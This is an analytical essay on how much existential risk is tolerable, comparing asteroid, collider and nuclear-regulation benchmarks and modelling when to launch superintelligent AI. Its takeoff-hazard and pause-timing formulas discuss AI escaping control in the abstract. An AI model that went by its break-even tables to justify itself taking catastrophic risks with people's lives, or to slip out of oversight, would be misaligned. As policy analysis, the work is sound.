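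The cosmic-ray argument and the asteroid test both compare a collider with nature, but only the first helps to estimate the collider's risk. A cosmic ray hitting the Moon is roughly the same experiment as a collision at RHIC, so the Moon's survival is evidence that the risk is small. The frequency of asteroids could only help to show that a risk of a given size is tolerable. Developers of advanced AI have nothing like the cosmic-ray argument, because there is no long natural record of superintelligent systems.

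### Limits a million times stricter, and stricter still

Kent also asked what limit would follow from rules that governments already apply. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm from a solid nuclear waste site to stay below one in 100,000 per year, with operators continuing to reduce it until it was below one in a million. The rule covers the most exposed group, typically between a few people and a few hundred. Kent takes an accident that kills about five. A one-in-a-million chance of five deaths is 0.000005 expected deaths a year, and the same expectation spread over the whole world gives

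0.000005 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

This is a million times stricter than the asteroid test, and it counts only people alive today. Kent then supposes that Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, each living for a century. Destroying the Earth would then mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. The Dutch reactor rule gives a limit within a factor of ten of this for eight billion deaths, although it does so by penalising large accidents and does not count future generations.

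Under the waste rule, future people deserve at least as much protection as present ones. But protecting people who will exist is different from ensuring that they exist, and Kent concedes that it is hard to say who suffers the loss if they never do. Readers with person-affecting views therefore need not set the limit below 10⁻¹⁵.

Even that figure is less firmly grounded in policy than Kent suggests. The British rule limits the risk to each exposed person. Applied literally to a danger that threatens everyone equally, it would allow a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying would be one in a million. Kent treats the rule as a cap on expected deaths, which makes the limit a billion times stricter. This seems closer to what a regulator would want, since few people would accept the same risk for a whole country as for five people living near a waste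 site. But it extends the policy, and no regulator had adopted it.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit on the risk of destroying the world, three in a million, has a shakier origin. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Emil Konopinski and two colleagues at Los Alamos analysed whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found no plausible way for the reaction to spread. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton had decided to proceed only if the chance of catastrophe was below three in a million. The calculation supposedly came out slightly lower.

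Nobody has explained how such a calculation could have worked. Kent notes that the Los Alamos report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the wartime work, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Bethe had agreed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the worry needed detailed examination (Bethe, 1946). But when a letter-writer named Dudley later revived Compton's figure, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The number also varies between accounts. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than Compton's figure.

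The figure is therefore worthless as an estimate, but it may still show how much risk Compton would tolerate. Kent thinks that Compton probably did say it, since he would have had every reason to correct Buck if wrongly accused of gambling with humanity's future. If so, Compton accepted in a single test as much risk as the asteroid test would allow in 3,000 years, because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Yet Buck also quotes Compton as preferring Nazi slavery to the chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which, taken literally, rules out accepting any risk at all. Kent also notes that the article caused no controversy in 1959, which is some evidence of how its readers saw the risk but hardly amounts to their consent.

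### Three rules that use a background rate

Other fields have used background risks in practice, and their experience is more informative than Compton's remark. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from accident records how much danger Americans would accept in return for a technology's benefits. He suggested that people use the risk of dying from disease as a "psychological yardstick" for other risks. People also seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

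Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and found the results fragile. The curve for involuntary risks was fitted to only four points. One, natural hazards, had no measured benefit, so Starr had placed it arbitrarily. Starr had concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, but without that point the best fit was a sixth power. The evidence for the disease yardstick was also weak. Starr had observed that more Americans travelled by car as driving became safer, until the risk levelled off near that of disease. But Otway and Cohen noted that real incomes grew about fourfold while car use grew about sevenfold, so more people may simply have been able to afford cars.

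Starr's method has a deeper problem when applied to extinction. Starr believed that society had reached acceptable balances through trial, error and correction, but nobody can correct an error that kills everyone. His benchmark, the death rate from disease, would also be far too high. Disease kills somewhat under 1 percent of people in a typical rich country each year. At an extinction risk of 0.8 percent a year, humanity would more likely than not die out within a century.

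In its 1986 safety goals, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its limits at a small fraction of background risk. An average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill five people in 10,000 each year, that person's annual risk from reactor accidents should be at most one in two million. The commission set the same ratio for cancer deaths. Many industry commenters had asked for 1 percent.

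This goal is the stricter form of the argument of dominant risk. It works tolerably well for reactors because it limits the increase in a resident's total risk of accidental death to a thousandth. The goal was never a regulation, though it influenced the commission's later decisions. Regulators also controlled the industry through licences and inspections, and nobody proposed exempting plants from these because residents already faced risks from driving. Applying the same ratio to Kent's asteroid figure would limit an artificial extinction risk to one in a trillion per year.

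Astronomers use a background rate for something else entirely. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, set out what astronomers call the Palermo scale, which compares a particular asteroid with the average danger from all objects that could hit with at least as much energy. If P is the chance that the asteroid hits, t the number of years until it would do so, and E its energy in megatons of TNT, then

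f = 0.03 × E^(−4/5)

R = P / (f × t)

Palermo score = log₁₀ R

Here f is the yearly background frequency of impacts that large. Suppose an asteroid has a one-in-10,000 chance of striking 50 years from now with an energy of 1,000 megatons. The background frequency is about 0.00012 per year, or 0.006 over the 50 years, so R is 0.017 and the score is −1.8. If the possible impact were only five years away, the score would be −0.8, because there would be less time for another object to strike first. A score of zero means that the asteroid is as threatening as the background.

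Specialists use the score to decide how much telescope and computer time an object deserves, not whether its risk is acceptable. An astronomer who finds an asteroid with a score of −2 may reasonably look at something else first, but nobody would conclude that we may let the asteroid hit, let alone steer one onto such a course. Chesley and colleagues also use an absolute measure, which multiplies an impact's probability by its energy. They regard this product as the appropriate guide to the threat to people, economies and the environment.

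Their choice of background is also useful. They use the long-run average risk rather than the risk from undiscovered asteroids, which is a poor reference because it shrinks as surveys find more objects. Anyone tying a safety limit to asteroid risk would need to make a similar choice.

### Where Russell's one in 100 million comes from

Russell's proposed limit on AI extinction risk is a slightly looser form of the asteroid test. His figure of one in 100 million per year equals the frequency that Kent gives for 10 km asteroids, before any allowance for human survivors. It is a reasonable estimate of the natural danger, but Russell's pre-trial testimony presented it as the level that "the human race would accept as reasonable". That is a claim about people's attitudes, and the frequency of asteroids is no evidence for it. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026)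 reports that the judge barred Russell from discussing extinction at the trial.

Russell has given another reason, which does not involve asteroids. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes him as arguing that if one in ten million per year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The limit should clearly be stricter for extinction, which is worse than a meltdown, but Russell's choice of how much stricter is harder to defend. He makes it 10 to 100 times stricter, which would match the difference in deaths only if a meltdown killed between 80 million and 800 million people. For a meltdown that killed 1,000, equal expected deaths would require a limit of about 10⁻¹⁴ per year, so the nuclear comparison supports a much stricter limit than Russell's.

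Russell concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Whitworth lists three executives' estimates of the probability of catastrophe: 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell's multiples fit the 10 percent estimate if that risk is spread over a century, or about one in 1,000 per year.

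These executives may also have meant a broader disaster than extinction. Amodei's figure was for catastrophic harm to humanity. But even if only one in 1,000 of the catastrophes they imagine would kill everyone, the resulting yearly extinction risk of one in a million would still be 100 times Russell's limit, so his verdict on current AI doesn't depend on the exact threshold. The threshold matters more to someone with a much safer system who wants to know when to stop improving it.

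### Adding to a risk that nobody chose

The risk from a new technology adds to the natural risk, although the argument of dominant risk treats the natural risk as a reason to accept the added one. If nature ends humanity at a rate n per year and the technology adds a, the expected time until extinction from these causes falls from 1/n years to 1/(n + a). A technology as dangerous as nature cuts that time in half, from 100 million years to 50 million at Russell's figure for both. The claim that humanity's prospects barely change is true only under the stricter form of the argument, where a is a thousandth of n and the expected time falls by about 0.1 percent.

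Even a small allowance becomes large if a thousand activities each use it in full. Everyday dangers add up in the same way. *Risk within Reason* (1990) gives the example of stroke, which killed roughly one American in 2,000 each year. Many decisions affect a person's chance of a stroke, each only slightly. Astronomers account for this kind of accumulation by adding the relative risks of separate asteroids before taking the logarithm, so ten asteroids that each pose a tenth of the background risk have a combined score of zero, equal to the background. A regulator using the asteroid test would also have to cap the total risk and divide it among the activities, which means deciding whose experiment or product deserves a share.

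People have not simply accepted the natural risk, either. Kent objects that the asteroid threat is avoidable with current and foreseeable technology, and governments have since paid for surveys and a successful deflection test. People seem to tolerate whatever asteroid risk remains after reasonable efforts to reduce it. Treating AI the same way would mean looking for affordable ways to make it safer, however its risk compared with that of asteroids. If the limit were tied to *unavoidable* natural risk, each improvement in asteroid deflection would, oddly, reduce the risk that a collider or an AI company would be allowed to impose.

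Hansson argues in *Fallacies of Risk* that the comparison involves the wrong alternatives. One example that Curry reproduces is close to the asteroid test. Somebody defends a technology on the grounds that a falling meteorite is more likely to kill you, but nobody can choose between the technology and the meteorite. A comparison directly guides a decision only when it is between options in that decision, so a pesticide should be compared with other pesticides or with ways of doing without one. Hansson adds that people usually accept a risk as part of a package that includes its benefits. Asteroids bring no benefits and people cannot decline them, so living with asteroid risk reveals little about which packages people would choose.

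For advanced AI, the relevant options include delaying a system, building it differently and not building it at all. Whitworth reports that Russell believes safe superintelligence is possible, but only by a long and difficult path that the industry is not following. If he is right, a company on the more dangerous path should have to explain why it did not take the safer one, and comparing its risk with the asteroid rate would not explain that choice.

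Kent's most forceful example is an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the risk, and defends itself by saying that these deaths are negligible compared with natural mortality. This defence is outrageous, even though the comparison is correct on Kent's figures. Everyone now alive will very probably die within 120 years. If that means six billion deaths, at least 50 million people die in an average year, and 10,000 is at most 0.02 percent of that. The industry therefore easily passes even the strict form of the argument.

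Some real industries, including coal power, do kill that many people, and governments allow them to operate. But their defenders cite the electricity, the jobs or the cost of closing them, rather than arguing that the victims would have died anyway. The example therefore shows that the natural death rate cannot justify a risk, but leaves open whether benefits could. Russell raises the same complaint about people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, asking what entitles them to "make the human race go extinct without asking us". A smaller chance of extinction makes this complaint less urgent, but it still applies because they would be imposing the risk without asking.

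Kent accepts that many thoughtful people find the asteroid test reasonable. If it became clear that most of the public agreed, officials could use it with some legitimacy. Because that legitimacy would come from public support, a different risk limit with equal support would be just as legitimate.

### Consistency and the impossibility of zero risk

Supporters of the test can reply that its critics are inconsistent. Someone who worries about a one-in-a-billion risk from a machine while ignoring a larger risk from asteroids seems to care more about who is to blame than about whether humanity survives. Kent can't easily dismiss this reply, because the argument for the 10⁻¹⁵ limit also appeals to consistency. Hansson's objection partly applies to Kent too, since nuclear waste is no more an alternative to a collider than an asteroid is.

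Kent's comparison is still the better one, because the waste rules show what a government decided when one party wanted to impose a risk on another. That is the kind of decision at issue, and asteroid risk doesn't involve one. The appeal to consistency is much stronger when the question is where to spend money. If a million pounds would remove more extinction risk from asteroids than from colliders, it should go to asteroids first. The Palermo scale provides this kind of ranking, but a low ranking does not entitle anyone to create a new risk.

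The harder reply is that no activity is entirely safe. Cato Institute's *Perils of Risk Avoidance* argues that if pursuing absolute safety from pollution and carcinogens lowers living standards for long enough, life expectancy must fall too. Kent considers a related complaint, that limits like 10⁻¹⁵ are utopian and would halt progress. Kent answers that people gave up too early on tightening the risk bounds for RHIC, since more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened them. Society could reconsider the stricter policy if somebody identified activities it would make impossible.

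Nobody can show that air travel, which helps diseases spread, adds less than one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year to extinction risk. The same is true of research on dangerous germs. A proof about an AI system could not establish a risk that low either without almost impossible confidence in its world model. A regulator who took this limit seriously would therefore have to ban many activities, weigh their benefits against the risk, or set a level below which a risk needs no justification.

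Kent accepts that benefits could justify a risk that is not negligible, though they could not make it negligible. One counterargument is that people happily shorten their own lives for pleasure, so perhaps humanity should not let tiny risks spoil its existence. Kent finds this arguable but sees no consensus on any value that could replace human lives as the basis for policy. The analogy is also imperfect because people such as mountaineers choose the risks they take.

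The natural rate is most useful for setting a level below which a risk needs no further justification. Kent's estimate of the extinction risk from asteroids spans a factor of ten, so an artificial risk a thousand times smaller than the natural one would change humanity's prospects by much less than the uncertainty about the natural risk. That is a fair reason to stop demanding ever more elaborate proofs, provided that the level applies to all such activities together, but it does little to justify leaving an easily removable danger in place. The British waste rules made a similar distinction at a higher level of risk. A site that met the legal limit of one in 100,000 still had to be made safer until its risk fell below one in a million.

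## Risks that grow with time and risks of a single transition

The asteroid test compares the risk from AI with a danger that need not involve AI. But a superintelligent system might be able to deflect asteroids, contain pandemics and perhaps prevent nuclear war. If so, each year of delay means another year of exposure to those dangers, and the background rate directly affects the choice between launching now and launching later. How much it matters depends on which dangers grow with time and which come from the launch itself.

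### Asteroids, minefields and atomic bombs

A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a certain condition, while a transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) illustrates state risk with a soldier, who is more likely to be shot by a sniper the longer their head is above the parapet. The example for transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

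Asteroids are a pure state risk. The yearly chance of an impact is nearly constant, so 20 years of exposure carry almost exactly twice the risk of 10. Nuclear war is also a state risk, although people created it, because the danger lasts as long as rival countries keep the weapons. Its yearly probability rises and falls with diplomacy.

A new technology can create both a one-time transition risk and a continuing risk, as nuclear weapons did. The worry that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere concerned a single event and was settled within moments of the explosion. The danger of nuclear war began at about the same time and has continued ever since.

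Bostrom treats the first superintelligent system as a transition risk on the condition that takeoff is fast, meaning that AI passes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The danger would then depend on how well people had prepared, and hardly at all on whether the takeoff lasted 20 milliseconds or 20 hours. A takeoff lasting months or years would mix the two kinds of risk. Running a capable model for another month gives it another month in which to escape control, while training a stronger one creates a system whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes both dangers in one formula:

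hazard rate = (risk per month of running the current model + risk per unit of progress × speed of progress) × exp(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion. Slowing down spreads the same progress over more months, which adds exposure to running models but leaves the total risk from the steps unchanged.

That last result assumes that transition hazard is proportional to speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) allows the hazard to vary with speed raised to a power ζ (zeta). Making the same progress twice as fast then multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as in the minefield. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, which could happen if dangerous experiments are worse when laboratories run them simultaneously. If ζ is 0, doubling the speed halves the risk, because the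 hazard is a state risk that depends only on how long the period lasts.

Toby Ord uses the term "transition risk" in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, draws on that book to suggest that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks are typically state risks, while human-made risks, which are much larger, are more often transition risks. This inference is shaky because human-made risks can also persist, as the risk of nuclear war does. Future technologies could likewise leave behind permanent dangers, such as cheap tools for making pathogens, which would increase the share of the total that is state risk.

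The classification affects how urgent a response is. Fitch, interviewing Ord about the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, said that state risks should be met as fast as possible and transition risks managed sustainably. The EA Forum entry makes a more careful claim about transitions, that there is no general presumption for or against delay. Whether to delay depends on what people would do with the time.

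### When another year of waiting pays

Suppose that one decision-maker can launch a superintelligent system at any time. Until the launch, humanity faces a constant hazard rate h from everything else. If the launch comes at time t, it causes an existential catastrophe with probability p(t). If it succeeds, all existential risk ends. To reach safety, humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch:

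P(success) = exp(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor, the chance of surviving the wait, shrinks as t grows. The second grows if safety research is making the launch less dangerous. To see which effect is larger, differentiate with respect to t:

rate of change of P(success) = exp(−ht) × [−p′(t) − h(1 − p(t))]

Here p′(t) is the rate at which the launch risk changes. It is negative while the risk is falling, so −p′(t) is the speed of safety progress. Waiting improves the odds as long as the expression in square brackets is positive, which means

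−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) > h

The left side is the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a successful launch, and the right side is the yearly chance of losing everything before the launch. The formula divides by 1 − p(t) because a catastrophe during the wait destroys a future that the launch might have destroyed anyway. If the launch has a 50 percent chance of failing, a given background risk reduces the overall chance of survival by half as much as it would if the launch were certain to succeed.

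Suppose p is 10 percent and falling by one percentage point a year. The chance of success is then 90 percent and rising by one point a year, so the left side is 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1 percent a year.

Humanity's survival record gives a "likely" upper bound on natural extinction risk of one in 87,000 per year. If launching AI now has a 90 percent chance of success, and a year of safety progress would raise that to 91 percent, background risk during the year lowers the 91 percent to 90.999 percent. The gain from safety progress is about 970 times the loss from background risk.

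A **background risk of one in 1,000 per year** is far above any plausible natural rate, so most of it would have to come from human activity. At this level, the benefit of progress is still 11 times the loss from delay, and waiting a year raises the chance of success from 90 to 90.9 percent.

If the launch risk keeps falling at this pace, it reaches zero after ten years. Waiting that long gives a 99.99 percent chance of success in the first case and 99.0 percent in the second. The decision-maker has no reason in either case to stop waiting when the launch risk reaches 5 percent, or even 1 percent.

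Launching immediately would be the better choice only if progress were much slower. At a launch risk of 10 percent, the break-even speed is 0.9 × h. With the lower background rate, that is about one percentage point every 970 years. With the higher rate, it is 0.09 points a year, or one point in 11 years. Research on a hard problem could well be that slow, so someone who believes the higher rate has to consider launching early. Someone worried only about asteroids and volcanoes should keep waiting if research is making any noticeable progress.

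A delay is also worthwhile only up to a certain length, however good the research. If the chance of success today is 90 percent, waiting makes no sense once the chance of surviving the wait falls below 90 percent. This happens after 105 years if the annual risk is one in 1,000, and after about 9,200 years if it is one in 87,000.

### The tolerable risk depends on the speed of research

A steady fall of one point a year produces no tolerable probability other than zero. To get a positive one, progress has to slow down. Suppose instead that research removes a constant proportion, r, of whatever risk remains, so that p falls quickly at first and ever more slowly later. Then −p′(t) is r × p(t), and waiting stops paying when

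p = h / (h + r)

| Remaining launch risk removed per year (r) | Tolerable p if h is 1 in 87,000 | Tolerable p if h is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 870 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 88 | 1 in 2 |

When h is much smaller than r, the tolerable risk is roughly h/r. If r is 10 percent, this equals about ten years of background risk. Because the tolerable risk is a one-off probability and h is a yearly rate, copying the asteroid figure into a safety rule would not give the right limit.

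Two regulators who agree exactly about background risk could therefore set limits a hundred times apart because they disagree about how fast safety research will progress. The slower they expect progress to be, the more danger they should accept. This is uncomfortable, but it follows from the set-up, because there is little point in waiting if it would not make the launch safer. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. Until someone does, the timing rule can't be used to calculate a tolerable p, though it shows how to do so.

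### Two attempts to put in numbers

Gan traces the condition for waiting to a model that Damon Binder published on the EA Forum in 2021. The model assumes that an aligned system lets humanity achieve its full potential and that an unaligned one causes extinction. The only objective is to maximise the chance of the good outcome, so the model ignores how people fare in the meantime. It also assumes that an attempt to build a system always produces one, but the best time to try is the same if an attempt might produce none, as long as little is lost when that happens.

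If the launch risk, p, falls by 10 percent of its remaining value each year and background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the best time to launch under the model is when p has fallen to about 1 percent. If p started at 10 percent, that would take 23 years. The overall chance of success would then be about 97 percent, compared with 90 percent for an immediate launch. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

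The model also implies that humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system, if background risk never falls below some positive rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly find that if technology stops advancing while some hazard remains, the chance of surviving forever is zero. If background risk is one in 87,000 per year, the chance of lasting another million years is about one in 100,000, so even a launch with a 99 percent risk of failure would be better than never launching. The argument assumes that background risk is permanent and cannot be reduced in any other way, so it is a poor guide to the next few decades, when people could work on both the launch risk and the background risk.

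In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) assumes a much higher risk at launch, guessing that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. McAleese also guesses that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. McAleese compares this with the state risk from natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which totals about 0.003 percent a year on Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*. On these figures, a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

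The timing rule makes the case for delay twice as strong, because at p = 50 percent a catastrophe during the wait destroys only a 50 percent chance of success. McAleese also says that total state risk is low enough to permit a delay of 1,000 years. Only about 3 percent of risk would accumulate in that time, but on the same figures research would solve the problem in about 50 years, so the other 950 would add risk with no benefit.

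McAleese thinks the stronger case for hurrying comes from the risks of other new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made risks, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8 percent this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. McAleese concludes that acceleration might reduce total risk if these other risks are larger than AI risk or growing, and that delay is better if they are relatively small or shrinking.

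Comparing the two totals is misleading, though, because the timing rule compares the risk of waiting another year with that year's gain. Spread evenly over a century, 8 percent comes to roughly 0.08 percent a year, slightly less than in the one-in-1,000 case above. On McAleese's figures, the chance of a successful launch initially grows by 2 percent a year, more than 20 times as much. A decision-maker who waited the full 50 years would have about a 96 percent chance of success.

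Catastrophic risks from technology may not be spread evenly over time. Bostrom argues for building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology but not the other way round. Humanity would then face one dangerous transition instead of two.

Suppose that a technology with an 8 percent risk of catastrophe will arrive in five years, when McAleese's launch risk would be 45 percent. Launching just before it arrives gives a 55 percent chance of success, and launching just after gives 51 percent. But about five more years of research would recover the loss, and a launch after 50 years would have a 92 percent chance of success. Hurrying is right only if research is about to stall, for example if it can never get the launch risk below 42 percent. The timing rule covers only the next moment,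 so when a risk arrives all at once, one has to compare whole plans. Bostrom and McAleese also discuss slowing the other dangerous technologies directly, which would gain time for alignment research without the extra transition.

### How much danger a successful launch would remove

Both models assume that a successful launch ends all existential risk. If some hazard rate v remains afterwards, the chance of surviving a long period of H years is

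exp(−ht) × (1 − p(t)) × exp(−v(H − t))

and waiting pays while

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) > h − v

The risk of delay includes only the part of the background risk that the system would remove. If other dangers carry a risk of ten in 10,000 a year and a successful launch would reduce it to six, the risk from a year's delay is four in 10,000. Vacuum decay therefore counts only if there is some reason to think that a superintelligent system could prevent it, and asteroid risk that governments are going to remove with telescopes and spacecraft does not count.

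Bostrom expects superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural existential risks, partly through space colonisation. He is more guarded about war, arms races and other failures of coordination, which he says would disappear "at least in scenarios where the superintelligence forms a singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order. If several powers each had a superintelligent system, much of this danger could remain. v might even exceed h, meaning that a successful launch would leave humanity in more danger than before. In that case, waiting would be better even if safety research had stopped. It is also an open question whether today's danger is temporary.

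Late research can also be more valuable if the danger continues after launch. Gan's main scenario counts hazard only until AI dominates top human experts at almost every intellectual task. When Gan extends the hazard past that point, delays late in development look better, because anything learned during them keeps protecting people afterwards.

### Whether a pause makes the launch safer

Bostrom gives two main reasons to expect launch risk to fall over several decades. People began working on how to control a superintelligent system only recently, so there should be much left to discover, and societies may become more peaceful and better at handling abstract risks. The risk depends on how much safety work people finish before the launch, rather than on time itself. Bostrom imagines speeding up everything by the same factor, which would change the dates but not the outcome.

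Stopping AI development could also stop some of that work, because researchers may be able to learn to control powerful systems only by studying them. Bostrom describes, but does not endorse, a related argument that Eric Drexler made about nanotechnology. Drexler argued that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, so the effort should begin early, while the technology is still far off. At most, this argument supports starting research early, and a decision-maker could accept it and still delay the launch.

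Gan adapts the timing rule to a pause partway through development:

value of a month's pause = m × A − w

A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the proportion of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard of running the current model for another month. The numbers come largely from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as judgements rather than measurements. Gan assumes that full automation of software engineering is followed by an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is 0.00235, so a month's pause removes a net 0.117 or so of cumulative hazard.

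Even at the start, waiting carries a risk of nearly 3 percent a year, thousands of times the "likely" bound on the natural rate. Almost all of this risk comes from the AI that companies are already running, and it grows as the models improve. By month 15.9, starting a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because the current model has become so dangerous and little of the takeoff remains to be made safer.

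The best time to start a pause also depends on how productive safety research is at each stage and how long its results stay useful. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, a 12-month pause should begin immediately. In Gan's scenario, moving the computing power used for capability research into safety research during that year cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, but half of any early knowledge no longer applies by then, the best time to start is month 9.2.

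Slowing down without learning anything about safety raises the risk of catastrophe, because dangerous models run for longer. One rule that Gan examines limits capability research to 7.7 percent of a company's computing power, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

### Who chooses the date

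Bostrom observes that there is no "perfectly benevolent, rational, and unified world controller" to carry out the best plan, and the people who do set the launch date may count different things as harms of delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), for instance, analyses timing from the standpoint of people now alive. A government may care mainly about its own survival, which is usually less secure than humanity's, so it has a higher h in Binder's model and therefore a higher tolerable p.

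Suppose the launch risk falls by 10 percent of its remaining value each year. If humanity's background risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1 percent. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the risk fell to about 9 percent. Suppose researchers publish a technique that cuts the launch risk from 12 percent to 8 percent. The government, which would otherwise have waited, launches at once, and everyone faces an 8 percent risk that more research could have reduced much further. The advance in safety may leave humanity worse off than if the government had kept waiting, unless something else restrains the government.

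Competition also limits how long anyone can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country's companies stopped work, its closest rival could catch up in roughly 12 months, and Gan uses this as the limit on any delay. A developer with a one-year lead therefore can't follow a plan to wait 23 years for a 1 percent launch risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that the risk depends on market structure, resource constraints and institutions as well as on technical matters.

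Delay can also increase competition. McAleese warns that if computer hardware keeps getting cheaper, more organisations will be able to afford to build superintelligence, including some too poor to employ a safety team. The risk from a careful developer's system could then fall every year while the risk from whichever system is launched first rises. The p(t) in the timing rule has to describe that first system, which the careful developer may not control.

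## Is today's danger temporary, and would AI end it?

Natural hazards are too rare to be a good reason to hurry to build superintelligence. A survival argument for accepting a substantial AI risk must therefore rest on dangers people have created, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Its strength depends on how large those dangers are and how long they would last without AI.

### The time of perils

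The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined that on many planets, intelligent creatures discover science, quickly gain the power to destroy themselves, and either learn to limit that power or perish.

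In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He judged the second many times worse, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. If the danger is temporary, the people who live through it may determine whether those later lives happen. Toby Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice* and, like Sagan, blames the danger on humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom.

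Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at one in six. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, mostly gave lower numbers. They were experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. They exchanged arguments and revised their estimates over several months.

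| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters' median: extinction by 2100 | Experts' median: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 6% |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The tournament's forecasts were for extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, while Ord also counts permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship. But that can hardly explain why Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is over 300 times the superforecasters'. The experts rated the risk from nuclear war higher than Ord did.

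Ord's total also includes 3.3 percent for unforeseen human-made risks, 2 percent for other human-made risks, 0.1 percent each for climate change and other environmental damage, and 0.01 percent for all natural causes. If the risks are independent, those other than AI total about 8.7 percent. More than half of that total comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, so it is hard to say how much of the total AI could prevent.

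### The break-even risk

The argument for tolerating more AI risk has four premises:

1. Other existential risks are high.
2. Advanced AI would greatly reduce them.
3. Nothing safer would do so in time.
4. AI would leave no lasting danger of its own.

If all of them are true, somebody who cares only about humanity's survival should accept some risk from AI. To find out how much, let R be the risk from everything else over some period, f the fraction of it that AI would remove, and p the risk that AI itself causes the catastrophe. Without AI, the chance of survival is 1 − R. With AI, humanity has to survive the system and then whatever other risk remains, so AI improves the odds, or at least does not worsen them, if

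(1 − p)(1 − (1 − f)R) ≥ 1 − R

Solving for p gives

p ≤ fR / (1 − (1 − f)R)

If R is 5 percent and AI would remove half of it, the highest acceptable p is about 2.6 percent. It is slightly above 2.5 percent because in some of the cases where AI destroys humanity, something else would have done so anyway.

| Risk from other causes over a century | Highest p if AI removes half | Highest p if AI removes 90 percent |
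|---|---|---|
| 8.7% (Ord, everything except AI) | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 3% (tournament experts, roughly) | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.6% (superforecasters, roughly) | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 870 (natural causes, "likely" upper bound) | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 970 |
| 1 in 10,000 (natural causes, Ord) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in a million (natural causes, at Russell's asteroid figure) | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

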